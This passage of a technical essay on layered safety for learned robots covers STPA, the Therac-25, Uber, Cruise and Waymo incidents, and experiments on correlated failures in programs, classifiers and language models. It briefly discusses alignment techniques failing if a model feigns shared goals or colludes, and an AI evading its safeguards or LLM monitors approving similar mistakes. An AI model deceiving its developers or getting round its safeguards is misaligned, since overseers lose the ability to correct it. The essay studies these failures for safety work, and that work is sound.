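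None of the robot's five layers failed by its own standard. The demonstrations were careful, and the policy passed its handover tests, which took place on an open floor. The monitor detected nothing unusual in the motion. The filter prevented a collision, and the contact forces stayed low. Another layer that checked for collisions or excessive force wouldn't have helped.

A second scenario involves timing. If the robot carries out 8 steps of each chunk at 10 steps per second, the command to open may be based on an image that is up to 0.8 seconds old. The employee may have let go in the meantime to get a better grip.

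The analyst turns these scenarios into requirements. One could be that the grippers open only if the arm is still and the wrist sensor registers a pull towards the person at that moment. A shelf would not produce this pull. A short program could enforce the requirement without any learned component, so it should be acceptable to engineers who want a simple last safeguard.

*Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) applies STPA to a real type of warehouse robot that carries shelves and goods among people at up to 2 metres per second. Negri, who heads robotics safety at Amazon Robotics, lists nine unsafe control actions and nine selected scenarios. Most of the scenarios involve a wrong process model rather than a hardware failure. In one, a passing robot blocks the laser scanner for 67 milliseconds just as a person steps into the gap. In another, the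 training data didn't prepare the perception model for the yellow vests that staff wear.

In his best example for this view, the designers planned for a fleet of 20 robots, but 50 are running, and the delay in processing sensor data grows from 22 to 180 milliseconds. No single robot has a fault, but at 2 metres per second, each one travels an extra 32 centimetres before it reacts. A test of one robot alone would not show the added delay.

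Negri derives eight safety requirements and proposes a supervisor that slows the robot in stages when conditions deteriorate. His figures are targets, because Amazon had not yet scheduled the ten-robot pilot when he presented the work. One target is to detect at least 98% of hazards in 50,000 test scenarios, which would allow 1,000 misses. Even a good STPA can therefore produce requirements that are too weak.

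The method also gives no probabilities, so an engineer can't tell from it whether a scenario will occur weekly or once a century. Its results depend on what the analysts think of, and a different team might have missed the shelf. A learned policy makes the fourth step harder still. In a conventional program, an analyst can look up the variable that records whether somebody is holding the box. A vision-language-action model has no such variable, so the analyst has to guess its process model from its behaviour.

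### Counting shared conditions instead of layers

Dung and Mai pursue a related idea for general-purpose AI models. They show arithmetically that ten protections are of little use if they all fail together, and ask how far the techniques developers actually use share weaknesses. They run no experiments, but argue from published research under which of seven conditions each of seven safety techniques might fail.

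Three of the techniques fit easily into how companies already train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to produce what they rate highly. A variant called RLAIF gives most of the rating to another AI model, which follows written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. According to Dung and Mai, five conditions threaten all three:

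- the models' abilities grow very large or jump suddenly;
- a model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals;
- training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour in many other areas;
- judging an answer is about as hard as producing it;
- good behaviour in training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

Two further techniques have different weaknesses. Representation engineering changes the internal values that a model uses to represent concepts such as honesty. In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. The following result shows how many conditions threaten every technique in the combination as techniques are added one at a time.

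| Techniques in use | Conditions that threaten all of them |
|---|---|
| RLHF | 5 |
| RLHF and RLAIF | 5 |
| RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong | 5 |
| The same three and representation engineering | 2 |
| The same four and debate | 1 |

By this count, going from one technique to three gains a developer nothing, but adding a fourth removes three of the five shared conditions. Dangerous generalisation remains. The only technique in the study that avoids it is Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies have little incentive to build it.

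The counts are rough because they don't distinguish slight weaknesses from severe ones, and because two techniques that share a condition may still fail on different occasions. The ratings are also debatable. In the paper's table, iterated amplification, in which a person splits tasks into parts for weaker models, has no weakness to deception or collusion between models, but Dung and Mai write in the text that it may be prone to both. They call the analysis exploratory, and it leaves out monitoring and testing, which resemble a robot's outer layers more closely than any of the seven techniques do. Robot developers will probably find the method more useful than the ratings.

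A more basic objection is that an intelligent adversary can cause combinations of failures that would almost never happen by chance. Suppose the robot's camera monitor and its scanner fail independently, each on 1 demand in 100, so that both fail together on 1 demand in 10,000. A saboteur who knows how to dazzle the camera and get past the scanner can make both fail together on every attempt. The same would apply to a highly capable AI model looking for ways around its safeguards.

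This is a good reason not to multiply failure rates when somebody is trying to cause the failure. Shared weaknesses still matter, though, because a saboteur who can defeat both safeguards with one trick has less work to do and fewer chances of being caught than one who needs a different trick for each. Dung and Mai also partly address the problem by including deception and collusion among their conditions. Most hazards in a warehouse, such as dust or a person kneeling behind a pallet, involve no adversary.

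### The Therac-25

The accidents that shaped this view predate robots that run on learned models. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents. She and Turner assembled the standard account from public documents.

The machine could treat patients with an electron beam or with X-rays, which required a far stronger beam. A turntable rotated the right equipment for each into the beam's path. According to BTW Media, three microswitches reported the turntable's position to the computer, and software checks replaced many of the electromechanical interlocks that had traditionally prevented dangerous combinations of beam and equipment. Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015) reports that the manufacturer, AECL, removed the hardware interlocks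 when it decided to rely on computer control alone.

In Tyler, Texas, in 1986, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry to electrons within a few seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. The software missed the correction, and the patient received a beam far too strong for the equipment in its path. Several other layers could have limited the harm but did not. The dose monitors couldn't measure such an intense beam and underreported the dose. The console displayed only "Malfunction 54", and the operator, who was used to harmless error messages, could resume treatment with one key.

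The last layer, learning from earlier accidents, also worked badly. A woman in Yakima, Washington, had received an overdose in December 1985, but Leveson and Turner report that nobody acknowledged a malfunction there until later accidents were understood. In STAMP's terms, the software, the operator and the manufacturer each had a wrong process model and received feedback that seemed to confirm it.

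Functional-safety engineers see the same history as an argument for hardware safeguards. *The Therac-25 Incidents* reports that the older Therac-20 contained the same software error involved in the Tyler deaths, but had hardware interlocks that limited the consequences. This comparison is unusually good evidence because the two machines shared the error but had different safeguards. AECL's eventual remedy included a circuit that stops the beam after one pulse if the radiation is too strong, which Leveson and Turner call "an independent safety mechanism".

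Even Leveson, who founded this view, thinks independent layers are valuable. She objects to how organisations come to give them up. In *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) writes that many hardware engineers have so much confidence in software that they eliminate hardware protections. Counting layers wouldn't necessarily reveal the loss, since a software check had replaced each hardware interlock.

### The death in Tempe

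On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into an automated test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published the official account in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

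The sensors worked. Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* quotes the agency's finding that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never classified her correctly or predicted her path. Smart Cities Dive reports that the classification alternated between vehicle, pedestrian and "other". According to *Blind Spot*, the system reset its tracking each time, so it had no record of her steady movement towards the car's lane. Reclassifying an object frequently and restarting its tracking after each change may both be reasonable design choices, but together they kept the system from predicting the path of a person its sensors had detected.

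The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's developers had disabled its emergency braking and steering because they behaved erratically, so the software waited a second and then began to slow the car gently. The car also had Volvo's factory emergency braking, but this was off whenever Uber's computer was driving. According to Streetsblog USA, Uber explained that Volvo had designed the car for a human driver and that the two systems weren't compatible at the time.

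The only remaining safeguard was the operator, who was watching a video on her phone. The NTSB found that her failure to monitor the road was the probable cause and that Uber's poor safety culture contributed. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one less than five months before the crash, and that its self-driving unit had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan. Each decision had a justification, but all of them made safety depend more on one person, whom the automation had left with almost nothing to do.

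Engineers who want a separate last safeguard can cite the car's factory braking system. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with the system on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Even with 1.2 seconds left before impact, a car braking from 40 miles per hour at 7 metres per second squared would hit at about 10 miles per hour if the brakes acted at once, or about 22 if they took 0.3 seconds to act.

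Developers who put the policy first can point to Uber's revised driving software. Uber told the NTSB that this version would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact, according to Fortune. Either change might have saved her, so the accident doesn't show which view is right. Neither view explains why nobody at Uber was responsible for checking what protection remained after each safeguard was switched off, a question investigators would also ask under Leveson's approach.

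### The Cruise dragging

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, one protective action undid another. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, struck her and stopped. It then started moving again to get out of traffic and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had classified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after such an impact, because a car stopped in its lane is a hazard to others. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera the whole time, but the software didn't classify or track them. In STPA's terms, the car gave a command that is normally safe but was dangerous in this situation.

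This accident fits the systems view better than Therac-25 or Tempe, because nobody had removed a safeguard. But it is also consistent with the other views. A learned detector trained to recognise a person under the car could have blocked the manoeuvre, and so could a fixed rule that the car must not move after a collision until someone has checked it. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that they would stay still after a similar crash. Such a rule leaves more cars stopped in the road.

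The failure also affected the regulators, whom STAMP counts as controllers. They depend on companies for feedback, but Cruise's first reports to the federal road safety agency left out the dragging. The agency later fined the company $1.5 million. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the accident.

### The San Francisco power cut

Two years later, many driverless cars in the same city stopped within a few hours of one another. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses (Fortune, 2025), and traffic lights went dark across almost a third of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and sometimes to ask a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company set up these confirmations "out of an abundance of caution"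 when its fleet was smaller.

Waymo (2026) gave the California regulator a timeline. The first traffic signals failed around noon, and the cars coped for some hours. At about 5 p.m. the requests rose far above their usual number, answers took longer, and some cars waited at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., its 829 cars in the area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these, the car then drove on by itself. Some of the stops had ordinary causes such as congestion, so the total overstates the effect of the failed signals.

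SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that stalled robotaxis delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Its figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis seems to be the number of stops rather than cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline. Waymo told the city that it employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide.

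To see how such a backlog forms, suppose a warehouse has 200 robots and three people who each answer one request for help a minute, or 180 an hour in total. Normally each robot asks once every two hours, which makes about 100 requests an hour. Then the lights fail, and each working robot asks every 15 minutes. Only 45 robots can keep working, because that many make all the requests the three people can answer. The other 155 stand still, and each waits about 52 minutes for an answer. A test of one robot in a dark aisle would have missed this backlog, because that robot would have waited only a minute.

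Stanford CIS notes that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, and that freeing them may be difficult for a system that treats each car as independent. Waymo's remedy was to have its cars ask for help less often. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes Waymo as saying that it can now tell the whole fleet about an outage, so that cars needn't contact remote assistance at dark traffic lights. If a similar message led the warehouse robots to ask for help only once an hour, 180 of the 200 could keep working.

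Waymo made the fleet safer by using one of its layers less, which suggests that the number of layers is a poor measure of safety. The change gives up a human check at dark intersections, but by Waymo's count the cars had crossed more than 7,000 of them that day.

A more conventional reading is also possible. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, called the event an "operational management failure", according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. All the cars depended on one group of remote workers, and an engineer looking for common causes could have found that dependency without STAMP. On either reading, the lesson for robots is that stopping is a safe state for one robot in an empty aisle but may not be for a hundred robots that block the way to the exits.

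A fleet can also stop because of a fault of its own. Reuters (2026) reported that at least 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 March 2026, and that police blamed a "system failure". Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) says that minor collisions occurred and some passengers were stranded on an expressway, where stopping is dangerous.

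### The accidents that layers prevent

Anyone who studies only accidents will underestimate how well the layers work. Suppose a fleet of robots makes 10,000 dangerous movements a year and the layers stop all but 10 of them. The 9,990 that were stopped are recorded in a log at most, while investigators write reports about the other 10, where every layer failed to prevent the harm.

The selection also affects which kinds of accident appear in the reports. Layers are good at stopping an accident that begins with one broken part, so the accidents that get through will mostly involve shared weaknesses and unforeseen interactions. This view predicts that pattern, but the same pattern would also appear if the layers were working very well. The reports are good evidence that interactions cause harm, but they can't show that a developer should spend less on layers.

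The Therac-20 shows how easily an accident can go unnoticed when it is prevented. At a radiation centre in Chicago, its fuses and circuit breakers kept blowing whenever new students began to use the machine, which the staff treated as a nuisance. A physicist there realised only after the Therac-25 accidents that the students' unusual typing had been triggering the same software error found in the Therac-25, and that the hardware had been protecting patients from it.

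Rules can require companies to record more. The 1,593 stops are on record because California defines a stoppage event and requires operators of driverless cars to report each one, whether or not anyone gets hurt. A warehouse operator could log every demand on every layer, including the harmless ones. The log would show how often the filter, the monitor and the scanner had each prevented an accident, and how often only one of them had.

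## How often do separately built components fail on the same inputs?

Recording enough joint failures in a log of demands to be useful takes years, and a developer has to choose the layers before the log exists. Many developers therefore have different teams write the components, or train the models on different data, in the hope that the components will make different mistakes. Software engineers began testing this hope on ordinary programs in the 1980s and found that programmers who never talked to each other still tended to make mistakes on the same inputs, because some inputs are difficult for almost everyone.

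### A model of shared difficulty

Eckhardt and Lee published the standard mathematical account in 1985. Imagine all the programs that competent teams might write for some task. The difficulty *θ*(*x*) of an input *x* is the share of these programs that fail on it. Someone who commissions a program gets one of them at random, so on input *x* it fails with probability *θ*(*x*). Its overall failure rate is the average difficulty of the inputs it meets in use:

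P(one fails) = E[*θ*]

Now suppose two teams each write a program without communicating. For any particular input, one team's failure says nothing about the other's, so both programs fail with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaging this over the inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[*θ*²] = (E[*θ*])² + Var(*θ*)

The last step is the definition of variance. The first term, (E[*θ*])², is the rate that independence would predict. The variance is positive unless every input is equally difficult. So, on average, separately written programs fail together more often than independence predicts, even if the teams have no contact.

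Joint failures can be much more common than independence predicts. If 1% of inputs have a difficulty of 0.1 and the rest have none, each program fails on 0.01 × 0.1 of inputs, or 1 in 1,000. Both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times the 1 in a million that independence predicts. When the first program fails, the input must be one of the difficult ones, so the second program fails with probability 0.1 instead of 0.001. Each extra program makes joint failure 10 times rarer, so three programs would all fail on 1 in 100,000 inputs. If failures were independent, each extra program would make joint failure 1,000 times rarer.

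A majority vote among three programs gains even less, because two wrong programs can outvote a correct one. In the same example, the vote is wrong on 2.8% of the difficult inputs, or about 2.8 in 10,000 inputs overall. It fails 3.6 times less often than one program, but would fail more than 300 times less often if the programs failed independently. On inputs with a difficulty above one half, the majority is more likely to be wrong than a single program. If any one layer can stop a robot, a single correct layer is enough, but every layer's false alarms also stop the robot.

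Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to programs written by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the joint failure rate becomes

P(both fail) = E[*θ*ᴬ*θ*ᴮ] = E[*θ*ᴬ] E[*θ*ᴮ] + Cov(*θ*ᴬ, *θ*ᴮ)

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. This happens when the inputs that are difficult for method A tend to be easy for method B, and the two programs then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. For example, one detector might find people in camera images, which is hard in dim light, while another finds them by their body heat, which is hard on a very hot day. The table assumes that each method has a difficulty of 0.1 on 1% of inputs and zero on the rest.

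| Share of A's difficult inputs that are also difficult for B | Both programs fail |
|---|---|
| All | 1 in 10,000 |
| Half | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 in 100, as chance would give | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| None | Never |

Mixing methods is also fairly safe. Since (*θ*ᴬ − *θ*ᴮ)² can't be negative, a pair with one component from each method never fails together more often than the average of an all-A pair and an all-B pair. The mixed pair can still do worse than the better of those two, so difference alone doesn't justify adding a poor method.

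According to the model, deliberate differences are therefore better than ones that arise by chance. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (Baudry and Monperrus, 2014) describes both approaches as established. In one, independent teams develop their own versions, and in the other, developers deliberately use different algorithms or data structures. But nobody can calculate *θ* for a real task, because that would require knowing the failures of every program that might have been written, so only an experiment can show how much difficulty varies.

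### Knight and Leveson's experiment

By the 1980s, some engineers were relying on separately written software. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, the programs run in parallel, and a voter takes the majority result. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. The Swedish railways ran two signalling programs around Gothenburg and switched the lights to red when the programs disagreed. Comparing two programs can't catch an error that both of them make.

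John Knight and Nancy Leveson designed an experiment to test whether separately written programs fail independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), they report that 27 students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked in Pascal, received 15 examples with correct answers, and were told not to discuss the task with one another. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests, a different set for each program, so that the tests would not filter out common faults.

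Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random inputs and compared its 241 outputs per input with those of a carefully checked reference program, counting any difference as a failure. The programs were good, and six of the 27 never failed, but on some inputs eight failed together. In a questionnaire, the students gave similar answers about which parts of the task were hardest, as the difficulty model would suggest.

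If the programs failed independently, their individual failure rates would determine the expected number of inputs on which two or more fail. The observed number exceeded this by enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

### The dispute over the result

The result threatened the main argument for N-version programming. Most criticism of the experiment came from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), one of the method's inventors, and his former students. They said the experiment measured the quality of a "casual programming process" and its classroom programmers, not of properly done N-version programming. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, includes rules for isolating the teams and requirements for diversity in the method. His group also cited a UCLA study of six programs in six languages, in which identical faults were rare.

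In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, though they conceded that the UCLA inputs might have been chosen to be difficult. They also argued that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because programs in their own experiment had often failed on the same input through faults that looked unrelated and lay in different parts of the code. A voter compares only the programs' outputs, so coincident failures matter even if the underlying faults differ, and the study with six languages had not tested for them statistically.

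Knight and Leveson's strongest reply to their critics was that others had reached the same result. In *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a group led by Eckhardt at NASA studied 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently. The group included John Kelly, one of the critics, and according to Knight and Leveson, its development method was close to that of the UCLA study with six languages.

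On independence, the evidence clearly favours Knight and Leveson. They had claimed only that the independence assumption failed for the problem they tested, and that predictions based on it might be too optimistic. The critics could still be right that a stricter development process would reduce shared failures, but no controlled experiment had compared processes. A stricter process might also increase shared failures, because a specification that fixes more of the design leaves the teams less room to differ. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for extremely reliable systems, no experiment could justify assuming independence.

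### The same experiment with coding agents

N-version programming was rare because five programs cost about five times as much as one. Language models have removed most of that cost, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out, and people have started to experiment with the technique again.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems in place of the students. They gave the original specification to 23 models through five coding tools and asked each for a version in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 tests. On a million random inputs, 27 of these programs never failed. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115.36 expected if failures were independent. The difference is 29 standard deviations,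 so chance can't explain it.

Most of the shared failures involved checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which two of the conditions in the specification require. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle may contain them. For points at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), the circle through all three has a radius of 5.05, while a circle of radius 1 is enough. This mistake appeared in programs in all three languages. Using a different coding tool helped little. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 65% of those from the same tool failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of those from different tools.

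Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and found that majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group. The table below compares these results with those of the two older experiments. The last column gives the highest rate expected if programs with these average failure rates failed independently.

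| Programs | Failures per million inputs, one program | Majority of three | Majority of three, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 by students (1986) | 700 | 40 | 1.5 |
| 20 by university teams (NASA) | 6,000 | 200 | 108 |
| 48 by coding agents (2026) | 387 | 131 | 0.4 |

Voting among the coding agents' programs removes far more of the failures they don't share than of those they do. The published counts are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 inputs. If so, the programs would average 157 shared failures and about 230 others each. Voting among three programs would eliminate almost all of the others but reduce the shared failures only to 131. An engineer therefore has good reason to add a second and third program, but no basis for multiplying their failure rates to estimate how often they fail together.

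The improvement from 387 to 131 also depends heavily on one poor program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, a single program would fail 173 times on average, and voting would reduce this to roughly 130. Ron and colleagues call their result the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful, but most of the benefit came from outvoting a program that a more thorough test would have rejected. The experiment used a single specification and only one attempt for each combination of tool, model and language.

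In a larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs by 12 models on 224 problems. A majority vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of that gain. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt. These results give developers more reason to use several models than the study by Ron and colleagues does, although even different models failed on the same tests far more often than would be expected by chance.

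### Correlated errors in image classifiers

A robot's perception relies on trained networks, and developers don't write the rules these networks follow. One might expect two networks with different data and designs to have less in common than two programs written from one specification. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, tested this by measuring the correlation *ρ* between the errors of two image classifiers. The correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the networks always fail together. If each network fails with probability *p*, then

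P(both fail) = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

For two components that each fail on 1 input in 1,000, the formula gives the following results.

| Correlation | Both fail, per million inputs | Share of one component's failures that the other avoids |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 11 | 98.9% |
| 0.1 | 101 | 90% |
| 0.24 | 241 | 76% |
| 0.6 | 600 | 40% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0% |

If two components each fail on about 1 input in 1,000, a correlation of 0.01 between their failures makes joint failure 11 times as frequent as independence predicts. At a correlation of 0.6, both fail on about 6 inputs in 10,000, so adding the second component reduces the failure rate by less than half.

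Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters, and others to recognise objects such as animals and vehicles in tiny colour photographs. They varied whether the two networks in a pair had the same training images, number of layers, and method of setting the initial parameters. When all three were the same, the networks' errors had a correlation of 0.71 for letters and 0.73 for photographs. When all three differed, the correlation was 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs. Nearly all of the reduction came from using different training images.

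The change in design was only one extra layer. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) compared more varied kinds of model on photographs from the same collection, using a different measure of correlation. Two convolutional networks, a type commonly used for images, had strongly correlated errors, but their errors correlated only weakly with those of other kinds of model, such as random forests. Differences in design may therefore help if they are large enough. However, Li and colleagues didn't try to make their models accurate, and a developer who needs a good person detector has fewer kinds of model to choose from.

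Gottschalk and colleagues also trained the networks to differ by adding a penalty when one network favoured the other's wrong answer. A mild penalty improved the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point. A strong penalty reduced the correlation from about 0.7 to below 0.3 but lowered the average accuracy from 91% to 72%. For the original pair, the formula gives about 6.5% of images on which both networks are wrong. Two networks with 72% accuracy would both be wrong on 7.8% of images even if they failed independently, so choosing the pair with the lower correlation would have increased joint failures.

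Giving the networks different views worked better. In another experiment, five networks each received images of three-dimensional digits from a different angle, and the average correlation was 0.24, compared with 0.67 for five networks that all received the same images of letters. The two experiments used different data, so the change of view may not account for the whole difference. But the result agrees with Littlewood and Miller's model, since a digit that is hard to read from one side may be clear from another.

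These numbers are a poor guide to how a robot's cameras would perform. The networks had only two or three convolutional layers, and each image showed a single letter, digit or object, while a robot has to detect people in cluttered scenes. The networks were wrong on 10% of letters and 34% of photographs, and nobody knows whether a correlation of 0.6 would persist in detectors that fail on 1 image in 1,000. It could fall as better training removes shared mistakes, or rise if the remaining errors are on images that are hard for every network.

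The correlation may rise with the networks' certainty. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the images into eight groups by how certain the networks were, and the correlation was close to 1 for the most certain group and about 0.25 for the least certain. If this also applied to person detectors, a second network would rarely correct the first one's confident mistakes. But the most certain group would contain few errors, and some of those may be mislabeled images, where both networks' correct answers are counted as errors.

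### Whether abler models make more similar errors

Language models now also supervise robots and review their plans, so it matters whether the models make more similar errors as they improve. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) examined this for 130 models that had answered the same multiple-choice questions.

Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so a measure of similarity has to subtract the agreement expected by chance. If two models are each 90% accurate and their errors are independent, they are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, for 82% agreement. If they instead agree on 91%, they exceed chance by 9 of a possible 18 percentage points, and their similarity is 0.5. For equally accurate models, this measure equals the correlation in the formula above. Goel and colleagues refined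 it by counting different wrong answers as disagreement and by using the probability each model gives to every answer instead of only its top choice.

One study divided models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its band. Similarity rose with accuracy on both sets of questions. Harder questions explained little of this increase, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

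All nine models that Goel and colleagues used as judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after accounting for the judged models' accuracy. One judge marked 71% of answers correct for a smaller model from its own family and 67% for a more accurate model from another company. A model reviewing a robot's plans might likewise approve a flawed plan because it would have made the same mistake.

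The study shows a pattern across models but doesn't establish its cause. It tested them on multiple-choice questions, which are very different from watching a robot. The models are also two or more generations old, and nobody seems to have repeated the measurement on newer ones, so the trend may have continued, stopped or reversed. The 2026 studies of coding agents found that errors still coincide, but they don't compare weaker and stronger models in this way.

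Even if the trend has continued, better models may still fail together less often, because they fail less often overall. Two models that are each wrong on 10% of questions, with a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, are both wrong on 3.7%. If better models are each wrong on only 1%, with a correlation of 0.8, both are wrong on 0.8%. But the second model avoids only 20% of the first one's errors in the better pair, compared with 63% in the weaker pair. A developer who replaces both models with better ones would probably get a safer robot, but would have less reason to count the reviewer as a separate protection.

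### What carries over to robots

Eckhardt and Lee's argument applies to robots because it requires only that some situations be more difficult than others, as they are in the warehouse. The person kneeling behind a pallet in the earlier example, whom the monitor, the filter and the scanner all missed, is an input with a difficulty of 1 for all three. The measured correlations don't carry over in the same way, because none of these experiments involved a robot or a dangerous situation.

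A robot has an advantage over a classifier because it sees the same person many times, but repeated images of one scene are no more independent than programs written from one specification. Suppose the monitor takes 20 images while somebody approaches, and misses the person in 0.9% of images on average. If the misses were independent, it would almost never miss the person in all 20. But suppose the misses all come from 1% of approaches, in which dust or a shelf makes each image fail with probability 0.9. The monitor then misses the person in all 20 images in about 12% of those approaches, or 1 in 800 approaches overall.

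A robot's layers also differ from each other more than the components in these experiments did. All the students wrote the same program, and all the networks in each experiment classified the same objects, whereas a force limit and a camera monitor do different jobs with different equipment. Darkness makes people harder for a camera to see but doesn't affect a force limit, so this pair is closer to Littlewood and Miller's case. Two camera-based layers have much more in common, and the experiments with programs and classifiers give reason not to assume that their failures are independent just because they were developed separately.

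## What the layers of a learned robot share

Layers on one robot can fail together because the same input is hard for all of them, or because they depend on the same thing. The warehouse robot's policy and monitor may have learned from the same recordings, receive images from the same cameras and run on the same computer. An engineer can find many of these common causes by studying the design before an accident, but estimating how often each one will make several layers fail is harder.

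### Training data

Demonstrations are expensive, so a developer may train the monitor on the same recordings as the policy. The effect depends on whether the recordings contain a mistake or leave something out. Suppose that in 200 of 4,000 recordings, a hurried demonstrator swings a box close past a colleague's head. The policy learns to do this occasionally. If the monitor learns which movements are normal from the same recordings, and raises an alarm only for movements that appear in fewer than 1 in 100 of them, it will accept the swing, which appears in 1 in 20.

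If the recordings instead lack something, such as a kneeling person, the policy has to extrapolate when it meets one, but this kind of monitor may raise an alarm because the scene is unfamiliar. A monitor trained to recognise people may miss the kneeling person, but it can catch the swing by measuring how close the box comes to a head. A developer with only one set of recordings can therefore still reduce shared failures by giving the monitor a different job from the policy's.

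The evidence comes from classifiers, not robots. In experiments by Gottschalk and colleagues, training on different images accounted for nearly all of the reduction in correlated errors. Li and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models on the same financial news and found correlated errors in more of the pairs than among their image classifiers. They attribute this to the similar design of language models, but the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of the shared fine-tuning data.

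### One pretrained base model

A base model turns an image into a long list of numbers, and the policy and monitor fine-tuned from it compute their outputs from those numbers. Suppose the base model produces almost the same numbers for a worker crouching in a brown jacket and for a stack of cardboard. If the developer leaves the base model frozen, neither the policy nor the monitor can learn to tell the worker from the cardboard, however much data they get. If fine-tuning also changes the base model, they can learn the difference, but only from recordings that show it.

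Li and colleagues tested part of this idea. They added one small trainable layer to each of eight pretrained image models and fine-tuned them to classify everyday objects, satellite photographs, handwritten digits and clothes. The error rates on the four tasks tended to rise and fall together from one base model to another. Two base models from the VGG family gave fewer errors than two from the ResNet family on every task. With text, the error rates on three sentiment or emotion tasks also moved together, while those for sorting news by topic followed a less similar pattern.

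These results suggest that a weak base model makes everything built on it worse. They don't show that two models with the same base fail at the same moment, because each task used different images and the comparison was between average error rates. For a robot, the timing of failures matters more than their average rate. To measure the timing, researchers would have to test a policy and a monitor on the same scenes, first with both built on the same base model and then with each built on a different one.

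Improvements to a shared base model can also carry over to the models built on it. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a technical report by Google DeepMind's robotics team, attributes its robot models' compliance with Gemini's rules on harmful content to the use of Gemini checkpoints, which are saved versions of Gemini.

### Whether Gemini Robotics has one base model or two

In Gemini Robotics, a reasoning model supervises the vision-language-action model (VLA) that moves the robot. If both are derived from the same base model, the supervisor may misread a scene in the same way as the VLA. Google DeepMind has documented which base model some of these models are derived from.

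| Model | Role | Base model named |
|---|---|---|
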